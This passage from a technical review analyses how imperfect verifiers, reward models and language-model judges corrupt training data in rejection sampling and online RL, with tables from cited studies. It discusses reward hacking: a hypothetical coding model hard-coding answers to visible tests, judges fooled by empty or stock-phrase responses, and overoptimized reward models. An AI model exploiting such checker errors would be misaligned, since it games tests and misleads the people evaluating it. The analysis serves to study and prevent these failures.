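Test suites also reject correct programs. TACO's tests accepted an average of 79.0% of the 7B model's correct programs, while HardTests accepted 91.7%. These false negatives often occur because a problem has several acceptable outputs, such as a set whose elements may appear in any order, and a plain text comparison accepts only one of them. About a quarter of the problems in HardTests need a special comparison function. Tests can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the tests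 that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair.

Stricter tests are an imperfect standard for measuring weaker ones. The original tests of MBPP accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests reject, but on inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Studies that treat the larger test suite as ground truth, as Stroebl and colleagues did, may therefore overstate the number of false positives.

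He and colleagues also ran an experiment with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They drew five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B and chose 4,989 problems for which at least one solution passed HardTests and at least one failed. They then made three training sets with one solution per problem: one of passing solutions, one of failing solutions and one of solutions picked at random. They tested the fine-tuned models on 105 competition problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The results give pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

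| Training set | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |

Fine-tuning on passing solutions gave better results than fine-tuning on failing ones on both measures. All three fine-tuned models did worse than the starting model on a single attempt, so on this measure selection only limited the damage from fine-tuning. The differences are small for a test of this size, where one percentage point is about one problem. The random set contained some correct solutions but still produced a lower pass@1 than the set of failing solutions, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect.

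This experiment does not measure how much rejection-sampling fine-tuning would gain from stronger tests, because HardTests sorted the solutions for all three training sets. He and colleagues compared stronger and weaker tests only with online RL, on about 5,000 problems. Training with TACO's tests gave 37.0% pass@1 and 57.1% pass@10, and training with HardTests gave 39.4% and 64.8%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

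Reasoning-level false positives can become far more common when the model already has the answer, as in rationalization. Suppose a model solves a problem validly in 5% of its attempts, and 2% of its invalid attempts reach the right answer. About 72% of the accepted solutions are then valid. If putting the answer in the prompt raises the share of valid attempts to 10% but also lets 90% of the invalid ones reach the right answer, only about 11% of the accepted solutions are valid.

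These rates are invented, but Singh and colleagues decided against using rationalization in ReST-EM after seeing a change in the same direction. They don't report how large the change was.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Qwen3-8B made up to eight attempts at each problem without hints, and a program compared the final answers with the key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. The later groups contained only problems on which all the earlier attempts had failed. Three graders with doctorates in mathematics examined 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

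| Share of accepted solutions graded as false | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. The model judges flagged far fewer solutions but showed the same pattern. Even if all the solutions the DeepSeek model flagged in the hardest group were faulty, removing them would still leave about a third of the rest faulty.

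The human figures depend on a strict standard. Under the instructions for the model judges, a solution fails if it has an unjustified jump that could affect the conclusion, even if the final answer is right. Only one person graded each solution, so agreement between graders was not measured. The figures also include errors in the answer key, as in the problem about √2.

A training set for rejection-sampling fine-tuning would probably contain a smaller share of false solutions than the study's. The study used preference optimization, which needs both an accepted and a rejected solution to each problem, so it left out problems that the model solved on every attempt. Rejection sampling would include these problems, and their accepted solutions are more likely to be sound.

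The paper's proposition about late-accepted solutions rests on three simplifying assumptions. The checker accepts every valid solution, it accepts invalid ones at the same rate f on all problems, and before any attempts, every value of the model's chance of solving a problem validly is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the expected chance that a solution first accepted on attempt n is false works out to

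nf / (1 + nf)

which rises with n towards 1. The human results fit this formula fairly well. Setting f to about 19% gives the observed 28% at two attempts, and then 37% to 44% for three to four attempts and 49% to 61% for five to eight. The observed 35% and 49% are at or just below the bottom of these ranges. In reality f must vary, since some problems are easier to guess than others, and the formula does not capture this.

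More false positives do not necessarily make a model worse. The researchers ran four rounds of preference optimization with different numbers of attempts per problem and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared the results with those of their own method, PACE, which uses two attempts and sometimes a correction.

| Model | Before training | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | PACE |
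|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 57.6% |

Only the Llama model did worse with more attempts, and by just one point. Qwen3-4B improved by about a point between two attempts and 16. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy without extended reasoning rose steadily from 33.7% to 36.3%. When the researchers trained the Llama model on 5,000 pairs regardless of the number of attempts, its accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4%. These results show mainly that large n brings little benefit for the extra computation, although *Mining or Synthesis?* presents it as harmful.

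In the experiment with false zeros in the answer key, the Llama model trained with 16 attempts ended at 19.1% after four rounds, even though 16 attempts matched far more of the false answers than two did. The model trained with two attempts fell to 12.7%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of usable training pairs. PACE ended at 20.4%.

PACE corrects failed attempts instead of sampling more. If both attempts at a problem fail, PACE gives the model a failed attempt and the right answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. This is a form of rationalization, so PACE checks the corrected solution by removing its final answer and having the model complete the remaining reasoning at temperature zero. It keeps the solution only if the model reaches the right answer again. PACE took about a fifth of the processing time of sampling 16 attempts.

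With the Llama model, removing the added check lowered accuracy from 22.2% to 21.0%. Accuracy was 18.0% when the model received only the right answer and not its failed attempt, a setup closer to rationalization in STaR. This was lower than the 21.7% from two attempts with no correction. The result fits the concern that rationalized solutions are poor training examples, but the researchers did not count how many were faulty.

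The check confirms that the reasoning leads to the answer, but not that each step is true. One of the paper's own examples concerns a pure imaginary number z with (2 + i)z = 1 + ai³ and asks for |a + z|. Writing z as bi gives 2b = −a and b = −1, so a = 2. The corrected solution has 2b = a instead, which would make a equal to −2, but then states that a is 2. The second error cancels the first, so the final answer, √5, is right.

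Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solutions, without the failed attempts for contrast, lowered the Llama model's score from 17.9% to 11.0%. PACE's benefits under preference optimization may therefore not carry over to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof checking rejects proofs with faulty steps. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a small program called the kernel checks every inference, so a proof whose errors cancel out would not pass. But the kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, which a person or a model must first translate from the original problem. This statement serves as the answer key and can be wrong in similar ways.

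Suppose the task is to prove that any number whose square is 2 is irrational, and the translator mistakenly declares the number to be an integer. No integer has a square of 2, so the assumption is never true, and anything follows from an assumption that is never true. The kernel therefore accepts a short proof that does not show that √2 is irrational. The same mistake can also make a true claim unprovable. If the task is to show that some positive number has a square of 2, the integer version is false, and the kernel rejects every attempted proof.

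Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reports 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof. The findings include statements that are vacuously true and statements that cannot be proved. Automatic translation also introduces errors. One system translates a model's answers into formal statements and then proves them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. About 15 of every 100 answers accepted by a filter built on that system would be wrong, each with a valid proof of something other than the intended claim.

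## Errors of reward models and language-model judges

A reward model's errors follow a pattern because it learns from pairs of responses which features went with people's choices, then scores new responses by the same features. When one of these features does not reflect quality, the reward model misjudges many responses that have it. A programmer can often trace a checker's mistake to a particular rule or a missing test, but a reward model has no such rules.

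### Features that go with preference

The Bradley-Terry loss falls when the reward model's scores better predict the annotators' choices, whatever the reason for those choices. Suppose annotators preferred the longer reply in 60% of training pairs that were otherwise alike. The loss is then lowest when the longer reply scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the shorter one, so the reward model learns to add a bonus for length.

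*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how a reward model's bonus for length can mislead. People may have chosen longer answers in the training data because they were more informative. If so, the reward model can use length to predict the choice, and selecting on its scores will also favour long answers that add no information. In other experiments, the same researchers saw models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

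Even a small bonus for long replies has a large effect when many replies are sampled per prompt. Suppose half of a model's replies are long, and the quality of long and short replies follows the same Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 on the reward model's scale. With a bonus of 0.41, the selected reply is long 61% of the time under best-of-4 selection, 67% under best-of-16 and 73% under best-of-64. Random errors would also lower the quality of the selected replies, but they would not make the replies in the training set longer on average.

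Reward models and language-model judges can give a reply a higher score than it deserves because it has headings and bullet points, agrees with the user or sounds confident. An annotator who shares the user's opinion may prefer the reply that agrees with it, and one who doesn't check the facts may prefer the reply that sounds surer. Such choices are mistakes, and training a reward model on more of them won't remove the bias.

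*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists four general-purpose reward models that score between 88.5% and 93.3% on the first RewardBench, but only 71.3% to 72.4% on RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences and style. The gap gives some idea of how much style and subtle errors matter together, but it does not separate the effect of style from the difficulty of spotting subtle errors.

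Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers used online RL to train a model against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing left the logic intact, that part of the gain came from how the model worded its reasoning.

### A synthetic test of best-of-n

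Studying how far selection can go before it does harm requires a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true quality of a response. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels.

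A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote n responses to each prompt. The proxy picked the highest-scoring one, and the gold model scored the pick. This part of the study involved selection alone, with no fine-tuning on the selected responses. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score, measured from the average of an ordinary response, with

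R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between selected and ordinary responses. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

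The table applies the formula to two invented reward models, both with α = 1.

| n | d | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With the smaller β, the gain hardly changes between 64 and 1,000 samples, so drawing too many mainly wastes computing time. With the larger β, the best number of samples, n, is about 6, and beyond about 150 the selected responses are worse than ones picked at random. Testing only n = 4 would show a fairly modest difference between the two.

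Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

A larger language model did not make the problem worse. Selection improved a 6-billion-parameter model less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's ordinary responses were already better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

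They also ran online RL against the same kind of proxies. The gold score again rose and then fell, but RL moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so distance is a poor way to compare RL with best-of-n. The two methods' results looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, although RL reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Independent Gaussian errors would not explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to selected responses that are unlike the proxy's training data. In these responses, a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. This fits Kwa and colleagues' later suspicion that the size of the errors depends on quality.

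The experiment leaves out some errors that a reward model for chat would have. It treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so it has no equivalent of an annotator's preference for confident replies. The proxies also share an architecture with the gold model, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to correlate with one another. The proxy and gold models may therefore overrate some of the same replies, which the experiment would count as good.

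### What later best-of-n results add

Later work supports the finding that selecting on a learned score can backfire, but the outcome depends on the task as well as the scorer. Iyengar, for example, reports contrasting results for Weaver on MATH-500 and GPQA. Coefficients fitted on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another.

Dorner and colleagues' proof also limits what one can infer from ordinary accuracy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. But their proxies all learned from one gold model, so they probably made similar kinds of errors. Open reward models are trained on different data and from different base models, so two of them can agree with people equally often and still differ in which responses they score highest.

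The good results of best-of-16 selection in *RewardBench 2* are consistent with Gao and colleagues' curve, since results for the reward model with β = 0.25 in the table above are still improving at n = 16. The *RewardBench 2* experiment compares reward models at a single n, so it can show which one picks better responses at that n, but not the n at which any of them would start to do harm.

### Reward models as correctness checks

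Some reward models estimate whether a solution is correct rather than whether people would like it. With a cutoff on the score, such a model can replace an answer key. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) measures the error rates of three open reward models used this way. The study is about online RL, but the researchers estimated these rates before training, on a fixed set of solutions.

For GSM8K, they set aside about 1,494 correct solutions and changed the numbers in half of them to make them wrong. For programming problems from APPS, they inserted bugs. The table adds the precision that a filter with these error rates would have on the easy problems (60% of samples correct) and medium problems (5% correct) used earlier.

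| Reward model and task | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision, easy | Precision, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 60.8% | 2.0% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, GSM8K | 67.6% | 21.6% | 82% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS | 76.7% | 53% | 68% | 7% |

AceMath rejects 39.2% of the correct solutions, the most of the three, but would still give by far the cleanest training set. Its errors resemble those of a strict answer checker. RM-Mistral-7B accepts the largest share of correct outputs but also more than half of the wrong ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a program works.

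These rates may not hold for a model's own samples. Changing a number in a correct solution often leaves a visible contradiction, but a model that misreads the question may reason consistently to a wrong answer. AceMath's strictness also depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

A language-model judge that receives the reference answer only has to decide whether a response agrees with it, not solve the problem. *VerifyBench* measures how much this helps. Yan and colleagues collected reasoning questions from 41 sources, had 22 models answer them, and asked at least two people to judge each retained answer. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so a judge that guesses would be right half the time.

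| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 55.4% |

Qwen3-8B with the reference does better than the four-times-larger Qwen3-32B without it. A reference provides little help to the weakest judges, which have trouble even comparing an answer with it.

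Reward models, which receive no reference, do about as well as judges without one, or worse. The four general-purpose models scored the correct response above the incorrect one for 62.4% to 69.6% of the questions. Two reward models specialised in mathematics did so for 75.9% and 78.0%, although they had scored lower on the first RewardBench. The test only required the models to rank two responses, which is usually easier than judging each one alone.

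Judges that are given a reference answer make many of the same errors as answer checkers. A judge may reject a correct list because its values are in a different order, or a correct formula because it is not simplified. GPT-4o was right on 90.2% of mathematical expressions overall but on only 78.1% of equations. The rule-based Math-Verify library scored 85.6% on numerical answers but 67.0% across *VerifyBench*, because a library for mathematics handles multiple-choice and text answers poorly.

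*VerifyBench* instructs its judge to compare only final results and to disregard mistakes in the reasoning. A judge that follows this instruction perfectly would accept the pen-shop solution whose two mistakes cancel out. Reference answers therefore reduce errors in judging final answers but don't help the judge find faulty reasoning.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. In one example, the question asks for a list of 19 words in alphabetical order, and the response gives only 17 of them, in the right order. People marked 709 of the 1,000 responses as incorrect, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, Math-Verify 76.0%, and the best judge, gpt-oss-120b, 87.9%. The five judges used to select the responses have lower scores partly because at least two of them had to be wrong about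 each one.

Some of the human labels are open to dispute. For one question in the harder set, about whether an investigation had sufficient resources, the reference answer is "no". The response was also "no", but with the explanation that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The annotators marked it correct, although a judge could reasonably mark it wrong for declining to answer.

Cai and colleagues reported often-quoted error figures for a language-model judge. Of 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the MATH-500 problems, the judge wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. Gupta and Joshi cite these results as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Both percentages are shares of all 500 answers, not of the wrong or the correct ones. The rule-based checker's 10.4% false negatives, mentioned earlier, are also a share of all 500 answers, so that checker rejected more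 than 10.4% of the correct answers.

False positives make up a much larger share of the wrong answers than of all answers. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves about 52% of MATH-500 before training. If that rate holds for these answers, about 240 were wrong, and the judge accepted 70% of the wrong answers and 69% of the correct ones. Filtering with this judge would then have left the share of correct answers roughly unchanged. This estimate is rough because the 52% depends on an automatic checker.

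This judge seems to have had no reference answer, since Cai and colleagues describe its input as the problem and the model's solution. Its result therefore belongs with the right-hand column of the table above, and is worse than most results there. This may be partly because the responses came from a model without instruction training. In one false positive, the response miscopied the problem and then repeated an empty answer box.

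### Filtering training data with different judges

*VerifyBench* includes an experiment with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate 64 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH. They filtered the solutions separately with Math-Verify and with each of four judges, whose accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 73.1% to 94.8%. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, on each set of accepted solutions and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP, another set of school maths problems.

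After equal numbers of training steps, the model trained on the selections of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate judge, did better on all three tests than the one trained on the selections of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the least accurate. This is direct evidence that a more accurate judge can produce a better training set, and the result isn't complicated by the model adapting to the judge, as it does during RL.

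The precision formula suggests that the gap between the judges is larger on harder problems. Suppose each judge accepts correct solutions at the same rate as it rejects wrong ones. On the easy problem, where 60% of samples are correct, 80% of the weaker judge's selections would be correct, compared with 96% of the stronger judge's. On the medium problem, where 5% of samples are correct, the figures would be 12% and 49%. The generator in the experiment is a strong mathematical model, so most problems were probably easy for it. A weaker generator might therefore have shown a larger gap.

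However, accuracy alone is not enough to choose a filter. A checker that accepts a third of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones has an accuracy of only 67% on a balanced set, yet every solution it keeps is correct. A judge that accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 95%, but on the medium problem only about a third of the solutions it keeps would be correct. The two judges in the experiment also differ in the number and difficulty of the solutions they accept, so precision may not be the only reason for the better test results.

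### Approval without a solution

Some judges approve responses that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave judges responses consisting only of a single symbol or a stock phrase that usually introduces reasoning. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting these responses. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The highest single rate was 95.1%.

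A later study searched each judge's own likely outputs for text that would win its approval. Approval rates with this text exceeded 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, since a model in training would have to come across the same text. With more realistic additions to a response, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

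A scorer's form of output also affects how easily it is deceived. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, simple patterns deceived verifiers that write out a verdict up to 77.9% of the time, while discriminative verifiers, which output a classification directly, were robust to the same patterns. A reward model with a numerical output is more like a discriminative verifier, but the emoji problem in Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that it can still respond to other surface features.

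In a single round of filtering, such responses do harm only if the model already writes them. If 1% of the samples on the medium problem contain no solution and the judge accepts 80.6% of those, it accepts about 0.8 blanks per hundred samples. A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions would keep 4.5 correct ones from the same hundred. The blanks would then be a minor problem, and a simple test for length or for the presence of an answer could remove them. They become more dangerous when the model can learn to produce them over repeated rounds or during online RL.

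### Grading with a rubric

For tasks without a single right answer, developers can give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rubric for the message to the flatmate might ask whether it gives a moving date, is polite, offers to help find a replacement and stays under 150 words. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a program adds up the marks. This gives open-ended writing something closer to an answer key. Gupta and Joshi point out that the judge can give a wrong verdict on a criterion, and that the criteria themselves can be badly chosen.

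The effect of wrong verdicts depends on how many criteria a message must meet to pass. Suppose the judge is right about each of the four criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others. If a message must meet all four, the filter accepts 66% of messages that do and 7% of those that meet only three. Like AceMath, it rejects many good outputs and accepts few bad ones. If meeting three is enough, the filter accepts 95% of messages that meet all four and 75% of those that meet three, but also 16% of those that meet only two.

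In practice, a judge's verdicts on different criteria are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that favors a confident tone may be too generous on every criterion at once. Adding more judges may not solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

Badly chosen criteria are harder to detect, because the judge can apply every one of them correctly. The rubric for the flatmate message has no criterion for honesty, so a polite message with an invented reason for leaving would get full marks. A criterion can also reward merely mentioning something. For example, both a vague promise and a useful plan satisfy "Offers to help find a replacement". These errors resemble a missing unit test, except that running a program can't settle whether the message was good.

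### Which way learned scorers err

Judges can readily accept bad responses, and Gupta and Joshi find that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. This does not establish that learned scorers always err towards acceptance, or that programs always err towards rejection. Yan and colleagues also point to this lean, attributing the large number of wrong responses in their harder set to a tendency of larger models to accept incorrect answers. That inference is incomplete without the share of wrong responses in the pool. If the models that wrote the responses were wrong more often than right on these questions, most disputed responses would be wrong even if the judges made both kinds of error at the same rate.

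Reward models and language-model judges do not always err by accepting wrong solutions. AceMath accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and judges given a reference answer reject some correct responses because of their form. Programs don't err in a single direction either, since unit tests with too few cases accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a scorer checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

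The same scorer can err toward rejecting correct responses in some settings and toward accepting wrong ones in others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of the correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. As the model writing the responses became stronger, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because the mistakes became more convincing. A filter built on this verifier would discard many of the rare correct solutions to hard problems and keep most of the wrong responses from a strong model.

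## What the model learns from the selected outputs

How the selected outputs change the model depends on the loss. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs raises the probability of all of them, including flawed ones. Online RL also lowers the probability of rejected outputs, so the same scoring error can have a different effect. Most experiments on scoring errors use online RL.

### Accepted and rejected outputs in the loss

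Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common online RL algorithm, samples several outputs per prompt and compares each one's reward with the rest of the group:

weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive weight makes an output more probable, and a negative weight makes it less probable. The table applies this to the four pen-shop outputs, with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones.

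| Output | Verdict | Weight in fine-tuning | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | accept | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, 57 | reject | 0 | −1 |
| Right answer from two slips that cancel | accept | 1 | +1 |
| "She has thirty-nine pens left." | reject | 0 | −1 |

Both methods reinforce the solution whose two mistakes cancel out. The correct answer written in words does not affect the fine-tuning loss, but GRPO trains the model away from it. Fine-tuning also makes such answers rarer, but only indirectly, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 and raising some lowers others.

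GRPO's weights also depend on how many outputs in the group pass. If the solution with two slips is the only one of the four to pass, its weight rises to 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. GRPO can therefore reinforce a false positive especially strongly when the problem is hard. If all four pass or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues tested how much a model loses when training ignores rejected outputs. They trained two models on mathematics problems with an answer checker, using 1,024 prompts per iteration and four samples per prompt. Their rejection-sampling method, RAFT, keeps the samples with the right answer, fine-tunes the current model on them and repeats. It is named after the method of Dong and colleagues but uses an answer key instead of a reward model.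 Because its rounds are so short, it is much closer to online RL than a single round of fine-tuning would be.

A variant, RAFT++, adds two corrections from PPO. It adjusts for the difference between the current model and the one that generated the samples, and it limits how much each update can change the model. Reinforce is a basic online RL algorithm, used here with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and −1 for rejected ones. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics test sets.

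| Method | Trains on rejected outputs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterated preference optimization | yes | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, so ignoring rejected outputs did little harm here. With the LLaMA model, Reinforce did worse than plain RAFT even though it used more information. Most of the damage came from prompts on which all four samples failed. Reinforce lowers the probability of all four, whereas GRPO gives them a weight of zero. Removing these prompts improved Reinforce more than any other single change that Xiong and colleagues tried.

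The final answer may be too coarse a basis for deciding what to train the model away from. Scoring errors are another reason for caution. If the answer key is wrong or the checker can't parse the format, all four samples for a prompt may fail even though they are correct. Reinforce would then train the model away from four correct solutions, while filtering would only lose the prompt.

The gains in the Qwen column are hard to interpret. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which online RL with random rewards raised this model's accuracy on MATH-500, one of the three test sets, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. The LLaMA column is therefore more reliable evidence of what the methods teach.

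### One flaw over several rounds

Suppose a flaw appears in a share h of a model's samples. The scorer accepts samples with the flaw at rate a and all other samples at rate b. The flaw's share of the accepted samples is then

h′ = h·a / (h·a + (1 − h)·b)

If fine-tuning reproduces this share, the next round starts from h′. Each round then multiplies the odds (the number of flawed samples for each unflawed one) by a/b. The flaw spreads whenever the scorer accepts flawed outputs more often than the model's other outputs.

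In this hypothetical example, 1% of a coding model's programs return hard-coded answers to the visible tests and always pass. The first two columns of figures show filtering when 30% or 90% of the other programs pass. The last column extends the earlier best-of-4 example, in which a flawed output always ranks first.

| Share of samples with the flaw | Filtering, 30% of others pass | Filtering, 90% of others pass | Best-of-4 |
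|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After 1 round | 3.3% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| After 2 rounds | 10.1% | 1.2% | 14.9% |
| After 3 rounds | 27.2% | 1.4% | 47.4% |
| After 4 rounds | 55.5% | 1.5% | 92.4% |
| After 5 rounds | 80.6% | 1.7% | nearly 100% |

Filtering spreads the flaw quickly on hard problems but hardly at all on easy ones, where programs without the flaw pass almost as often as those with it. Best-of-4 nearly quadruples the share of programs with a rare flaw in each round, regardless of difficulty. Filtering spreads a rare flaw even faster than best-of-4 if fewer than a quarter of the other programs pass.

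If the model copies the training set exactly, repeated filtering on the same problems raises the flaw's share only in the first round, so the filtering figures assume new problems of the same difficulty each round. The table also assumes that the model gets no better at writing honest programs. As it improves, b rises and the flaw spreads more slowly. If fine-tuning closes only half the gap between the model and the training set, the first round raises the flaw's share from 1% to 2.1% instead of 3.3%.

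Restarting each round of training from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, doesn't remove a flaw learned from the selected outputs, because the fine-tuned model still generates the samples for the next round. The flaw can therefore spread to later rounds, which may have contributed to the fall in ReST-EM's test accuracy on APPS.

A smaller scoring advantage takes effect more slowly. If the model copies the selected replies exactly, three rounds of best-of-4 selection are equivalent to choosing the best of 64 original replies. The earlier length bonus of 0.41 would then raise the share of long replies only from 50% to 73%.

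For online RL, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for the share of false positives among accepted outputs to grow. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output and that the model changes continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are false positives. For correct outputs, false positives and rejected outputs, let G, H and N be the directions in parameter space that raise each group's probability fastest, measured on a log scale. Then q grows if and only if

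(H − G)·(G − N) + q‖H − G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours false positives over correct ones. The second term is never negative. It grows with q if the directions stay the same, so false positives can lead to more false positives.

The formula is easiest to interpret for a model with three outputs (one correct, one false positive and one rejected), each with its own adjustable parameter. The condition then reduces to q > 1/2, so the more common accepted output displaces the other. Exact filtering would leave their ratio unchanged. In a real language model, outputs share parameters, and false positives can spread from a share well below 1/2 or disappear from one above it.

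Average reward can rise while correctness falls. If the acceptance rate goes from 50% to 60% while the share of false positives among accepted outputs goes from 10% to 30%, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct drops from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues show that this happens when the loss from the higher share of false positives outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

### Random errors and errors the model can trigger

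Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. Under online RL, such errors largely cancel out. Correct outputs earn an average reward of t and incorrect ones f, so the difference is t − f instead of 1. The checker used earlier to illustrate precision, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02, would give a learning signal 88% as strong as a perfect checker's, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

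When the same checker filters samples on the hard problem, where 0.5% of samples are correct, only 18% of the solutions in the resulting training set are correct. The two results are compatible because online RL also trains on rejected outputs. If the checker's errors are random, the wrong solutions that pass resemble the wrong solutions that fail. Online RL makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, and these effects mostly cancel. Fine-tuning only on accepted outputs makes the wrong solutions that pass more likely, with no offsetting effect from those that fail.

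Repeated filtering can still overcome random errors. The odds of a correct solution grow by a factor of t/f in each round if the errors fall on different outputs each time. With t = 1, f = 0.2 and a model that is right 5% of the time, three rounds of exact copying would raise the correct share to 21%, 57% and 87%, while a perfect checker would raise it to 100% in one round. Random errors therefore delay learning over many rounds of fine-tuning, much as they do in online RL, but after a single round, most of the errors are still in the data.

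By the same arithmetic, selection can also reinforce outputs that trigger an error in the checker. Suppose that 5% of samples contain a word that always makes the checker accept them, and 20% of the others are correct and pass. The share of samples with the word then rises from 5% to 21%, 57% and 87% over three rounds of selection and training.

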